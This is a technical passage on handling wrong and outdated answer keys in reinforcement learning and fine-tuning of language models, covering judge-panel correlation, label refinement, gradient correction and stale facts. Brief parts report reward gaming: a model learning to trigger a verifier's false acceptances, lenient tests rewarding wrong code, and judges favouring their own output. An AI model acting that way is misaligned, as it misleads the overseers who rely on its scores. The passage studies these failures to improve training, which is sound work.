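If models made their mistakes independently, agreement on an answer would be very strong evidence that it is correct. Suppose three such models each miss 10% of four-option questions and choose at random among the wrong options when they do. All three would pick the same wrong option only about once in 9,000 questions.

Real models agree on wrong answers far more often than independent models would, because they learn from much the same text and pick up the same habits. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a whole panel of models agreed on a wrong answer to four of 198 science problems, not counting two doubtful cases. Each time, the models had followed a shared convention or rule of thumb. On a chemistry problem, for example, they all reported enthalpy per mole, as is customary, but that was not the right answer.

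The same pattern appears in questions about images. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases. Shuffling the answers between questions reduced this to 26–27%, about the rate expected by chance.

Better models do not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express the effect as the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

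$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56 when they judged which of two responses was better. By this formula, they are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues also made ten judges by prompting each of five weaker open models in two ways. Their errors had a correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. The Jais filter used two of the three stronger models, so unanimity among its judges may be weaker evidence than it appears.

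Wrong keys can exaggerate these correlations, because every judge that correctly rejects a wrong key seems to make the same error. The three strong judges contradicted the key on only 7–9% of the pairs, which came from RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which Land and Bikel flagged about 10% of the questions. Some of the shared errors were therefore probably correct answers. When Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the keys for the ten weaker judges, the correlation barely changed. But those judges were right only 63% of the time, so they made many real errors. For judges that are right more than 90% of the time, even a few wrong keys could account for much of the correlation.

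A trainer can reduce shared mistakes by choosing models that differ. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the errors of strong and weak judges had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five weak judges to six strong ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for three strong judges alone.

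*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) offers a way to choose models without answer keys. The paper measures how differently two models write by how much one model's text helps a compression program shorten the other's. Among pairs drawn from 38 models, those that wrote most differently shared about half as many errors beyond chance as those that wrote most alike. Choosing models this way should make a panel more varied, but it cannot remove a mistake that all the models learned from the same textbooks. The procedure includes a model with tools because a calculation or an official source can correct such a mistake.

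### Models that favour their own answers, and confident guesses

A model may check flags that it helped to raise. GPT-5.4 was one of the ten models whose votes produced the cybersecurity flags, and it then decided whether the keys were wrong. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that models preferred their own output to better human work. A checking model with that preference would reject too many correct keys.

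Berriche and colleagues measured a related bias and found it small. GPT-5.4 scored 0.22 points higher when it graded its own answers against the keys than when Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded them. But a model has much more opportunity to favor its own answer when it decides whether that answer or the key is right than when it only compares the two, so a trainer should use a checking model from outside the panel and hide where each answer came from.

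A confident answer may also be a guess. The Jais team tested models on short factual questions and let them decline to answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the judges in the team's filter, declined fewer than 2% of the questions they failed to answer correctly. Asking the same model repeatedly does not reliably expose such guesses. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), models answered each question eight times with the options in different orders. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash gave the same answer all eight times on 46% and 35% of the questions, and about 18% of those answers were wrong.

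A checking model should therefore have to supply evidence that a person can test, such as a passage from a source or a calculation. This doesn't settle every dispute. Of the four verdicts that people did not confirm in the cybersecurity audit, two were mistakes by GPT-5.4, and the evidence cited for the other two was not enough to decide the question.

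## Dropping, correcting or down-weighting a suspect key

Once an audit has flagged a key, the trainer can remove the question, correct the key, or keep both and reduce their effect on the update. Removal takes the least work, but it discards a lot of good data when most flags are false alarms. In the cybersecurity audit, removing every checked question would have discarded nearly three correct keys for every wrong one. Many of the models got the correctly keyed questions wrong, so they may have had the most to learn from them.

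### What a filter throws away

Trainers often filter a dataset by having a strong model solve its problems. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *AceReason-Nemotron* for two reasoning models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Many of their mathematics problems came from online sources, and text-recognition software had garbled some questions and answers. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, attempted each problem up to eight times, and the researchers kept it only if R1's majority answer matched the key. They often found ambiguous wording or recognition errors in the problems R1 consistently failed. About 49,000 problems remained after this and several other filters. They also removed every programming problem that R1 failed all eight times.

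The filter discards any question where the model's majority answer disagrees with the key, so it removes hard questions that the model gets wrong as well as questions with wrong keys. Suppose 50 of 1,000 keys are wrong, and the model's majority answer matches 90% of the correct keys and 10% of the wrong ones. The filter removes 45 wrong keys and 95 correct ones. The error rate falls from 5% to 0.6%, but about two-thirds of the discarded questions were sound questions that the model could not solve.

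The five wrong keys survive because the filtering model makes the same mistakes as the keys' authors. They may do disproportionate harm. Both AceReason models started from versions already trained on R1's output, so they had probably picked up some of R1's mistakes, and when a wrong key matches one of these, training rewards the mistake from the start.

The filter also limits what a model can learn from the data, because it keeps only questions whose answers R1 could already find. That is acceptable for a 7-billion-parameter model that still has much to learn from R1, but it is a drawback for a developer whose own model is the strongest available. That developer would keep the questions the model already answers correctly most of the time and lose the ones it could learn most from. Chen and colleagues found that hard questions produced the largest gains. Late in training, they removed every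 question their model solved in more than 6 of 16 rollouts, and results improved significantly.

A narrower filter would discard fewer useful questions. If eight attempts end in eight different answers, the model cannot solve the question, and its failure is little evidence about the key. If all eight end in the same answer and the key differs, either the key is wrong or the model is consistently making the same mistake. The AceReason filter discards both kinds of question. A trainer could discard or check only the second kind, but would then keep some garbled questions, whose keys are mostly inactive.

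Results depend heavily on the warning sign used to identify suspect keys. A standard method from image classification keeps the examples with the lowest training loss, on the theory that models fit correct labels first. Yang and colleagues tried this with half the keys wrong and active, and the average score on six mathematics tests fell from 35.5% to 18.1%. In RLVR, a low loss often means that all the rollouts earned the same reward, so the method selected questions the model could not learn from.

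### Repairing keys before training

Correcting a wrong key keeps its question in the dataset, which matters most when many keys are wrong. In Zhu and Kang's BIRD experiment, dropping the faulty questions would have left only 228 of 600.

The cost of correcting a key varies widely by subject. A physician may have to review a disputed medical score, while a program can often test a repaired test suite. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of MBPP, a set of short Python problems, in which 16 sample programs per task were enough to predict where lenient tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of those wrong rewards. In another study they cite, an automated process repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for a total of $3.60.

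The trainer's rollouts show which flagged keys to check first. If none of 16 rollouts matches the key, the key is inactive for now and the check can wait. If 14 agree on another answer and two match the key, an expert's time is better spent on that key. The counts need updating during training, because an inactive key can become active as the model changes.

### Correcting keys during training

Online Label Refinement (OLR), the method that Yang and colleagues propose, uses the model's own answers to replace keys while training continues. For every question and every epoch (one pass through the dataset), it goes through these steps:

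1. Sample eight rollouts and find the majority answer.
2. Record the share of rollouts that gave it.
3. Fit a straight line through the shares recorded so far, and check whether it rises by more than 0.05 per epoch.
4. Check whether the current majority answer is also the one that has been the majority in the most epochs.
5. If both checks succeed, use the majority answer as the key for this epoch. Otherwise, use the original key.

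For the first five epochs, the method only collects the shares and trains on the original keys. It relies on the early phase of training, when correct keys on other questions also help the model with the wrongly keyed questions.

Take the earlier question whose true answer is 12 and whose key is 14. Its history might look like this:

| Epoch | Rollouts answering 12 | Rollouts answering 14 | Majority answer | Its share | Key used |
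|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 14 | 0.375 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 0.375 | 14 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 0.5 | 14 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 0.5 | 14 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 12 | 0.625 | 14 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 | 12 | 0.625 | 12 |

By the sixth epoch, the fitted line rises by 0.057 per epoch and 12 has been the majority answer in five of the six epochs, so 12 becomes the key. The old key would have given the two rollouts ending in 14 an advantage of +1.73 and the five correct ones −0.58. The new key gives the correct ones +0.77 and all the others −1.29.

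Yang and colleagues tested the method on 800 mathematics questions with the small model Qwen3-4B-Base. They made inactive wrong keys from strings the model was unlikely to write, and active ones from wrong answers it gave during training. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests. Before this training, the model scored 24.8%.

| Wrong keys | Inactive, without OLR | Inactive, with OLR | Active, without OLR | Active, with OLR |
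|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

The method helped in every case, by an average of 3.6 points for inactive keys and 3.9 for active ones. But the gains follow no clear pattern. With active keys, they fall from 5.8 points to 1.7 and then climb to 6.4 as the error rate rises, which suggests that chance differences between runs are large.

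The results also depend heavily on the threshold. With half the keys wrong and active, a threshold of 0.05 gave the gain of 6.4 points, but 0.025 gave a loss of 0.1 and 0.075 gave a gain of 1.3. With the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, the method added 1.2 points for active keys and 0.3 for inactive ones. A trainer using the method on a new dataset should probably expect a gain of a point or two rather than six.

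OLR can also replace correct keys with wrong answers. When half the keys were wrong, it selected over 40% of the questions in both the correct and the wrong half, and fewer than 5% of the answers it substituted were wrong. If it selected 40% of each group in a dataset of 1,000 questions with only 50 wrong keys, and 5% of its substitutions in each group were wrong, it would fix 19 wrong keys and replace 19 correct ones with wrong answers. The results may be better in practice, because the model's majority answers would probably be more accurate with so few wrong keys. Still, OLR is better suited to a subset of questions whose keys have been flagged as suspect than to a mostly correct dataset.

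OLR's most serious limitation is that it can keep a wrong key when the model already knows the right answer. If seven or eight of the eight rollouts are right from the first epoch, their share has almost no room to rise, so the slope cannot reach 0.05. OLR can also undo its own correction. If the share of rollouts answering 12 reached 100% in the ninth epoch and stayed there, the fitted slope would drop below 0.05 in the sixteenth, and 14 would become the key again. A single rollout that answered 14 by mistake would then be strongly reinforced. A trainer can avoid both problems by also accepting a majority answer whose share has been high and stable for several epochs, but the model's most consistent errors could then replace correct keys.

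### Correcting the gradient

Another approach leaves the keys alone and adjusts the rewards for how often they are wrong. Backward correction replaces each reward $r$ with

$$\hat r=\frac{r-\rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

where $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are again the rates at which wrong answers earn 1 and right answers earn 0. If they are 10% and 20%, a reward of 1 becomes 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.14. A right answer, which earns 1 in 80% of cases, then gets exactly 1 on average, and a wrong answer gets exactly 0. The average is now correct, but individual rewards vary more, and increasingly so as the denominator $J$ approaches zero.

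This correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean removes the shift and dividing by its standard deviation removes the scaling. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either left out the division, as in Dr. GRPO, or divided by an estimate of how much the true rewards vary. To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20% of the questions, deliberately corrupted half of the correct answers, and counted how often the reward model misjudged each kind. For GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, this gave 747 correct and 747 incorrect answers, enough to estimate $J$ to within about 0.11.

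The correction raised a small Llama model's score on GSM8K from 52.5% to 59.2% when the rewards came from a model that rejected 39% of right answers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the correction raised Qwen3-4B's score from 39.5% to 45.2% when the researchers randomly flipped rewards at rates of 10% and 20%. Qwen3-4B reached 52.2% without flips.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a forward correction that needs only the false-negative rate $\rho^-$, the share of right answers marked wrong. It weights each rollout so that the average weight is zero for right answers and negative for wrong ones. One suitable pair of weights is $\rho^-$ for a rewarded rollout and $\rho^- - 1$ for an unrewarded one. With $\rho^-$ at 20%, these are 0.2 and −0.8. A right answer then gets $0.8\times0.2-0.2\times0.8=0$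 on average, while a wrong answer that earns a reward 10% of the time gets $0.1\times0.2-0.9\times0.8=-0.7$. The update makes wrong answers less likely, and because probabilities must add up to 1, right answers become more likely.

Gupta and Joshi explain that a trainer can estimate $\rho^-$ during training by sending about 10% of the checker's rejections to a small verifier model. With artificial errors that depended on the answer's format, the score was 31.2 with forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, the corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward.

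Both corrections assume that the error rates are the same for every question, which is far from true when some keys are wrong. The Dr. GRPO version shows what happens when a single pair of rates covers correct and wrong keys alike:

$$\hat r_i-\operatorname{mean}(\hat r_1,\ldots,\hat r_G)=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{J}$$

The correction increases every advantage by the same factor, so it makes updates stronger without changing which rollouts they favour. This can help when random errors have weakened the signal relative to a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, as in El Mansouri and colleagues' setup. But it also raises the advantage of a lone rollout that matches a wrong key, from +0.94 to +1.34 when $J$ is 0.7. So it is unsurprising that forward correction failed on question-dependent errors even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true rates.

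Separate rates for each question would solve the problem in theory, since a negative $J$ reverses the update. But a trainer who knows that a question's false-negative rate is 100% already knows that its key is wrong, and can correct or drop it. Gradient correction is therefore better suited to grader errors. Even for those, it needs a calibration set with trusted answers, because errors in the calibration keys would distort the estimated rates.

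### Supervised training against a confident model

Many developers use supervised fine-tuning before or instead of RLVR, training the model to reproduce written answers token by token. The distinction between active and inactive keys no longer applies, because the model trains on the supplied answer whether or not it would ever have produced it. The training signal is strongest for tokens to which the model had assigned a very low probability.

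In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) call a supplied token a "confident conflict" when the model gives it a low probability and the model's entropy is also low, meaning that the model strongly favours some other token. As a test, they excluded tokens in the lowest 15% on both measures. This nearly eliminated the loss of general abilities that fine-tuning usually causes.

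Their method, Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT), reduces the weight of such tokens instead of excluding them. It multiplies each token's loss by

$$\tilde H_t=\frac{H_t}{\ln 20}$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy over the model's 20 most probable next tokens. The weight is 1 if all 20 are equally likely and 0 if the model is certain. Suppose the model gives 97% to "12" and 3% to "14", and the supplied answer is "14". The weight is then 0.045, so this token has less than a twentieth of its usual effect. If the model were torn equally between four answers, the weight would be 0.46.

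In mathematics training, Diao and colleagues found that EAFT preserved general abilities better than ordinary fine-tuning, with little loss in mathematics performance. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average on three general tests by 4.6 points, while EAFT lowered it by 1.0. The model averaged 69.4% in mathematics after ordinary fine-tuning and 69.3% after EAFT. With GLM4-9B, the general average fell by 6.0 points after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.9 after EAFT.

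These experiments did not include wrong keys. The training texts were 19,000 correct answers from a larger Qwen model, so most of the conflicts were probably about wording or method. EAFT should also weaken the effect of a wrong key that contradicts something the model has learned. But its weighting depends only on how certain the model is, so it weakens a correct key just as much when the model is confident and wrong. This problem is larger after RLVR, which can make a model overconfident in its wrong answers too.

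EAFT also does not carry over directly to RLVR, where the model trains on its own rollouts. Diao and colleagues found that most tokens in such rollouts either have high probability or appear where the model is uncertain, so few contradict a confident prediction, and those are the tokens EAFT down-weights. A comparable safeguard in GRPO would reduce a question's weight when nearly all its rollouts agree on an answer other than the key. Like EAFT, it would also protect the model's firm misconceptions.

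### Replacing every key with a majority vote

A trainer who distrusts all the keys can do without them. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) uses the majority answer among the model's rollouts as the key and rewards each rollout that agrees with it. Gupta and Joshi report that at the start of training in the original study, only 37% of these keys were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

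The two figures are compatible because a wrong key still gives the right reward to most wrong answers. Suppose two of 16 rollouts give the same wrong answer, and the other 14 give 14 different wrong answers. The vote picks the repeated answer as the key. Two rollouts wrongly receive 1, but the other 14 correctly receive 0, so 87.5% of the rewards are right. If the key is correct on 37% of questions and the remaining 63% all look like this, 92% of all rewards are correct.

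That figure makes the training signal look better than it is. The 14 rollouts correctly scored zero each get an advantage of −0.38, while the two mistakenly rewarded get +2.65 each, so on this question the update strengthens only a wrong answer. The share of correct rewards also falls as more rollouts agree on the wrong answer. If 14 of the 16 later do so and none is right, only two rewards are correct.

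*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* suggests why training can still work when some majority votes are wrong. At practical batch sizes, a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the wrong votes did not move the five models examined in a shared direction. An update based on majority votes was as similar to one based on correct answers as two separate correct-answer updates were to each other. This result covers only single updates, and a full training run with correct answers still ended ahead of one with majority votes.

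On small datasets, the gains can be large. TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, although the model had probably seen some older contest problems. But Gupta and Joshi cite a study with training sets of ordinary size in which every reward based only on the model's own output eventually led to collapse, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In another study, rollout accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, also as the reward rose.

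In Yang and colleagues' experiments, TTRL averaged 36.9% on the six mathematics tests, slightly above ordinary GRPO with half the keys wrong (35.5% if the wrong keys were active, 36.1% if inactive). With 10% wrong, GRPO did better than TTRL (38.2% if active, 44.5% if inactive). Abandoning all the keys would therefore be the better choice only if the set were very bad.

A limited number of outside labels can prevent the collapse. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) studies which questions should receive correct answers when the rest rely on majority votes. Gupta and Joshi report that labeling 20% of the questions prevented collapse when they targeted which ones to label, but not when they chose them at random. The best-performing strategy, Oracle, tended to pick questions whose majority answer was wrong.

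Much of the difference comes from how many labels go to questions where the majority answer is wrong. Suppose that is true of 250 of 1,000 questions, and the trainer can get 200 labels. If the trainer picks questions at random, about 150 labels will confirm answers that were already correct, and about 200 wrong answers will remain. If every label goes to a question with a wrong majority answer, only 50 will remain. In practice the trainer doesn't know which majority answers are wrong, so real targeting will fix fewer. Disagreement between models is an obvious way to look for them, but it misses the mistakes the models share.

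Some outside checks need no human labels. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that accepts a majority answer only after a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. In one example, it averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training on correct answers. Another method used a tool-based verifier whose approvals were right only 25% to 39% of the time. Giving approved answers extra weight in the vote beat ordinary majority-vote training on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding everything the verifier rejected made results worse. This is some evidence that, when a check is unreliable, down-weighting a suspect item is better than dropping it.

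The amount of outside checking needed depends on what has gone wrong. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a model could learn to trigger false acceptances. When training would otherwise have plateaued, using a trusted verifier on every tenth step meant that progress was only delayed. Preventing collapse took a trusted verifier on every second step, and the model still kept producing the trigger.

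### Choosing a treatment

| Situation | Treatment | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| A source, calculation or test run can settle the answer | Correct the key before training | Reviewing time |
| Models agree on another answer, and some rollouts match the key | Set the question aside until an expert has checked it | Temporary loss of some hard, sound questions |
| Models give many different answers, and none matches the key | Keep the question if compute is cheap, otherwise drop it | Wasted rollouts, or loss of a hard question |
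| Many suspect keys share an author or a convention | Have an expert correct them as a group | Expert time |
| Too many scattered suspect keys to check | Online Label Refinement, on the flagged questions only | Some correct keys overwritten, and sensitive settings |
| The keys are right, but the checker rejects right answers | A better checker, or gradient correction | Extra compute, or a trusted calibration set |
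| Supervised training on answers that contradict a confident model | Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning | The model keeps its confident mistakes |
| No usable keys | Majority vote in a short run, with outside labels for doubtful questions | Collapse while the reward still rises |

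## Keys that were right and have gone out of date

A dataset has to be corrected repeatedly, because more of its keys go stale as facts change. The effect of a stale key on training depends on when the fact changed relative to three dates.

### Three dates

The dates are the day someone wrote the key, the day the model's training data ends (its knowledge cutoff), and the day the model answers the question. If a fact changes once before the model answers, there are four cases:

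| When the fact changed | Key | Model | What a reward for matching teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the key, before the cutoff | Old | Current | Repeating the old fact |
| After the cutoff, before the key | Current | Old | Guessing, or searching if the model has a search tool |
| After both | Old | Old | Keeping a shared error |
| Before both | Current | Current | The right answer |

In the first case, the model loses reward for giving the current answer. Such keys often affect training, because the old answer used to be true and the model has probably read it many times, so it may still give it. Training then strengthens the old answer at the expense of the current one. The risk is probably greatest for facts that changed shortly before the cutoff, since few documents in the training data mention the change.

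Without search, a model can usually only guess at an answer that is newer than its training cutoff. Responding that it doesn't know scores 0, the same as giving the outdated answer, while GRPO strongly reinforces a lucky guess that is the only correct answer in its group. Many questions like this would train the model to guess confidently about recent events. If the model has a search tool, the same keys reward it for looking things up.

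If the fact changed after both dates, the model usually gives the same answer as the old key. When all the rollouts give that answer, GRPO makes no update. But if one rollout reaches the new answer, through a search or a calculation, GRPO strongly suppresses that rollout.

### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture held that if a polynomial map from a space to itself can be reversed near every point, then another polynomial map reverses it everywhere. On July 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, which came from work with the AI model Claude Fable. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The map sends both $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$ and $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ to the same point, so nothing can reverse it everywhere. In *A digestion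 of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, Terence Tao explained that the conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions but remains open in two.

Suppose a dataset from 2025 asks for the status of the conjecture in three dimensions, and the key is "open". A model whose training data runs to October 2026 answers "disproved" and gets 0. A model whose data ends in early 2026 answers "open" and gets 1, although that answer is now wrong.

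In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes a real exchange of this second kind. Shortly after the announcement, Cook asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample. Claude replied that "no counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture has been found", though it offered to look at a source. Training on the 2025 key would reinforce this answer, even when the user's question mentions the counterexample.

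Updating the key to "disproved" creates the other problem for a model with older training data, which can now earn the reward by guessing. If the dataset contains many recently solved problems, the easiest strategy is to call every famous problem solved, which would be wrong for the conjecture in two dimensions. In mathematics, a model could in principle earn the reward honestly by finding a counterexample itself, but it cannot work out the name of a company's new chief executive by reasoning.

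Whether the old key was ever right depends on how the question was worded. The answer "open" accurately described what mathematicians knew in 2025. A key that called the conjecture true would have been mistaken from the start, because the conjecture was false even before anyone found the counterexample.

### How many keys have expired

Jiang and colleagues selected questions with changeable answers from five older benchmarks and searched the web for the current answers, as of July 19, 2025. They then counted how often a model gave the current answer but got no credit because the key was old. The table shows how often this happened for three of their eight models, as a share of the questions with changeable answers.

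| Benchmark | Released | Expired keys | Llama-3.2-3B | Ministral-8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% | 9% | 18% | 20% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 64% | 9% | 17% | 17% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 14% | 24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% | 11% | 15% | 22% |

These shares would be smaller if they included questions whose answers never change. They are probably also too high, because the method counts any difference between the key and the search result as an outdated key, even if the key was wrong from the start. Human reviewers also accepted only about 90% of the retrieved answers they checked. BoolQ's questions are all yes-or-no, and it is hard to believe that the answers to 64% of those counted had flipped.

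The GPT-4o-mini column may also be inflated, because the same model extracted the "current" answers from the search results. On Natural Questions, its 24% is almost the same as the share of expired keys, which would mean that it gave the current answer to nearly every question whose key had expired. Ministral-8B played no part in the extraction, so its 14% to 18% is better evidence that old keys penalise current knowledge.

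Jiang and colleagues suggest that newer models lose more points to outdated answer keys, but their data are mixed. Llama-3.2-3B, from September 2024, lost fewer points this way than Llama-2-7B, from July 2023, on all five benchmarks. The extent of a model's knowledge probably matters more than its release date.

Newer datasets also go out of date. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested models on 144 fast-changing questions from three datasets, two of them from 2025. In 76% of the annotation errors they found, the answer had since changed, and in another 10% the source page no longer supported the key. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 70.1% with web search. The researchers kept the faulty keys when scoring, so the true accuracy may be higher.

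Other clean-ups do not separate expired keys from other faults. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) revised SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. They removed near-duplicates and balanced the topics, which left 1,218 questions, then compared each key with its sources and with answers from models that could search. They removed 145 questions (12%) because they were ambiguous or the sources conflicted, and corrected some of the other keys. This process would not distinguish a page that had changed since the question's author read it from two pages that had never agreed.

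### Search agents trained on old answers

Developers often train search agents, models that look up information before answering, on old question sets. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes agents that search the live web and train on keys from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. If the answer to a question has changed, an agent is rewarded for answering from an old page but not from an up-to-date one. Training could therefore make the agent worse at recognising which page is current.

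*DeepResearcher* (2025) uses the model DeepSeek-R1 to remove time-sensitive questions before training, such as one asking for Apple's current chief executive. A second filter then removes every question for which the untrained agent gives the keyed answer at least once in ten attempts without searching, so that the agent has to learn to search. If the first filter misses an outdated key and the agent already knows the newer answer, the agent's attempts will probably not match the key, so the second filter will keep the question in the training set.

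Another approach is to have the agent search documents as old as the keys. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), the search tool retrieves from KILT, a fixed collection of Wikipedia text, although the tool's description presents it as a web search. This makes the reward fair, because the agent can find the expected answer. But the agent doesn't learn to choose between old and new pages, and old documents can override what a model knows. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B agreed with current facts slightly more often than with the keys when it saw only the question. When it also saw the dataset's old passage, it agreed with the keys more often, by 12 percentage points.

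### Checkers that break when websites change

For computer tasks, the answer key is often a program that checks the result, which can also go out of date. OSWorld, a benchmark from the research group XLANG Lab, tests models on everyday tasks on a Linux computer. Epoch AI found that about 10% of its 361 tasks depend on live websites. One task is to find the cheapest hotel in New York on TripAdvisor, and its checker looks for elements at exact positions in the page's code. If TripAdvisor rearranges the page, the checker will reject a correct solution.

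XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) lists changes to websites and software that had broken tasks. The site speedtest.net removed a button for exporting results as a CSV file, so a task that relied on it could no longer be done as intended. Chrome changed the addresses of its settings pages, and airline sites redesigned their search forms. The lab had spent over 400 hours checking the tasks before their release in April 2024. By July 2025, it had collected about 300 problems of all kinds, including ambiguous instructions, which took about ten people two months to fix.

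Many of the repairs made the checkers less dependent on page layout, for example by comparing web addresses instead. The repairs also make progress harder to track, since a model can score higher simply because the tasks now work. Epoch AI reports that about 10% of the instructions have changed even since the 2025 revision.

*OSWorld2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the successor benchmark, avoids live sites. According to Snorkel AI, a company that worked on the project, the team runs its own versions of 31 commonly used websites. The checkers stay valid as long as these copies stay the same, but an agent trained only on the copies would learn layouts that may later change on the real sites.

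Answers to programming questions also go out of date. *Still Fresh?* (2026) compares snapshots of software repositories taken a year apart. LangChain, a library for building applications with language models, had 11,037 documents in its main repository in October 2024 and 3,628 in October 2025. A key that quotes instructions from the 2024 snapshot may no longer describe how the library works.

### Putting a date in the question

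The easiest remedy is to ask about a fixed time. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) restricts one of its tests to facts that don't change and to questions that name a date, such as who was US president in 1995. If an existing dataset records when its keys were written, a trainer can add "as of" and that date to each question.

A year alone is often too vague a date for a key. FreshQA is an early benchmark for changing facts, and its maintainers update the keys periodically. When Hu and colleagues used it, they told models to answer as of a given year, and to use the end of that year if they needed an exact date. Under this rule, a key written in March 2026 that calls the Jacobian conjecture open would be wrong, because the counterexample appeared in July.

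Adding a date also doesn't fix every question. The answer to "Was the conjecture open in June 2025?" will always be yes. But adding "as of June 2025" to "Is the conjecture true in three dimensions?" doesn't change the answer, because the conjecture was already false then.

### Expiry dates

A trainer can also give each key an expiry date based on the type of fact, and stop using it after that date until someone has checked it. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts 4,031 questions into twelve classes by how soon their answers are likely to change, from within an hour to never. Using a model to sort questions saves labour but is unreliable. The best of six open models chose the right class 52% of the time, and the right class or a neighbouring one 79% of the time. The reference labels also came from a model, and people agreed with them on 76% of a sample.

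The expiry date has to be much earlier than the typical lifetime of the answer. If answers of one type last $T$ years on average and change at random times, the share that has expired after $t$ years is

$$1-e^{-t/T}$$

If answers last four years on average, 22% of the keys will be out of date after one year and 63% after four. To keep that share below 5%, the trainer would have to check the keys about every two and a half months. Keys for facts that change on a schedule, such as who holds an office with fixed terms, need fewer checks.

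Some facts have no steady rate of change. Piryani and colleagues found that 28% of their questions have answers whose expected lifetime depends on circumstances. The leader of the Olympic medal table, for example, can change hourly during the Games and then stays the same until the next ones. The Jacobian conjecture had been open for decades, so any expiry rule based on its history would have set the expiry date far too late. In such cases, it is better to search the dataset for related keys whenever a major result appears.

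### Checking against live sources

Some keys can update automatically. In *LiveSearch*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) store each key as a short program that queries a financial data service. Each question, such as one asking for a share's latest closing price, keeps the same wording. A daily job reruns the programs and saves the dated results. Of 109 answers, 76 changed at least once between September 14 and 16, 2026. Even with some tolerance for rounding, the previous day's answer was wrong for 66 questions one day and 68 the next.

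Old data can still be current. One program returned a Chinese deposit rate dated January 15, which was still the latest figure in September. "Latest" also needs a precise definition. For US shares, the programs use the last settled trading session, so an agent that reports a newer, unsettled price gives a different answer. The main drawback is access, since the data service is proprietary. The method also only works for facts that a database records. In training, the verifier must compare each rollout with the key for the day the model produced it.

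A model with web search can check other facts, but the pages it finds can mislead it. When Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini the right documents, it answered 70.8% of the questions correctly. Adding outdated pages lowered this to 64.6%, and adding a more varied mix of real but misleading pages lowered it to 55.6%.

If only a few keys are out of date, letting such a checker overwrite them could therefore introduce more errors than it fixes. It is safer to have a person compare the dates of the sources whenever the checker's answer differs from the key.

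### Credit for a dated answer

A model whose knowledge ends in early 2026 could honestly say that the Jacobian conjecture was open as of its cutoff. A verifier could give this answer partial credit and reserve full credit for the current one. An old answer that included its date would then score higher than one that didn't, but the trainer would need a history of each fact and a verifier that can read dates.

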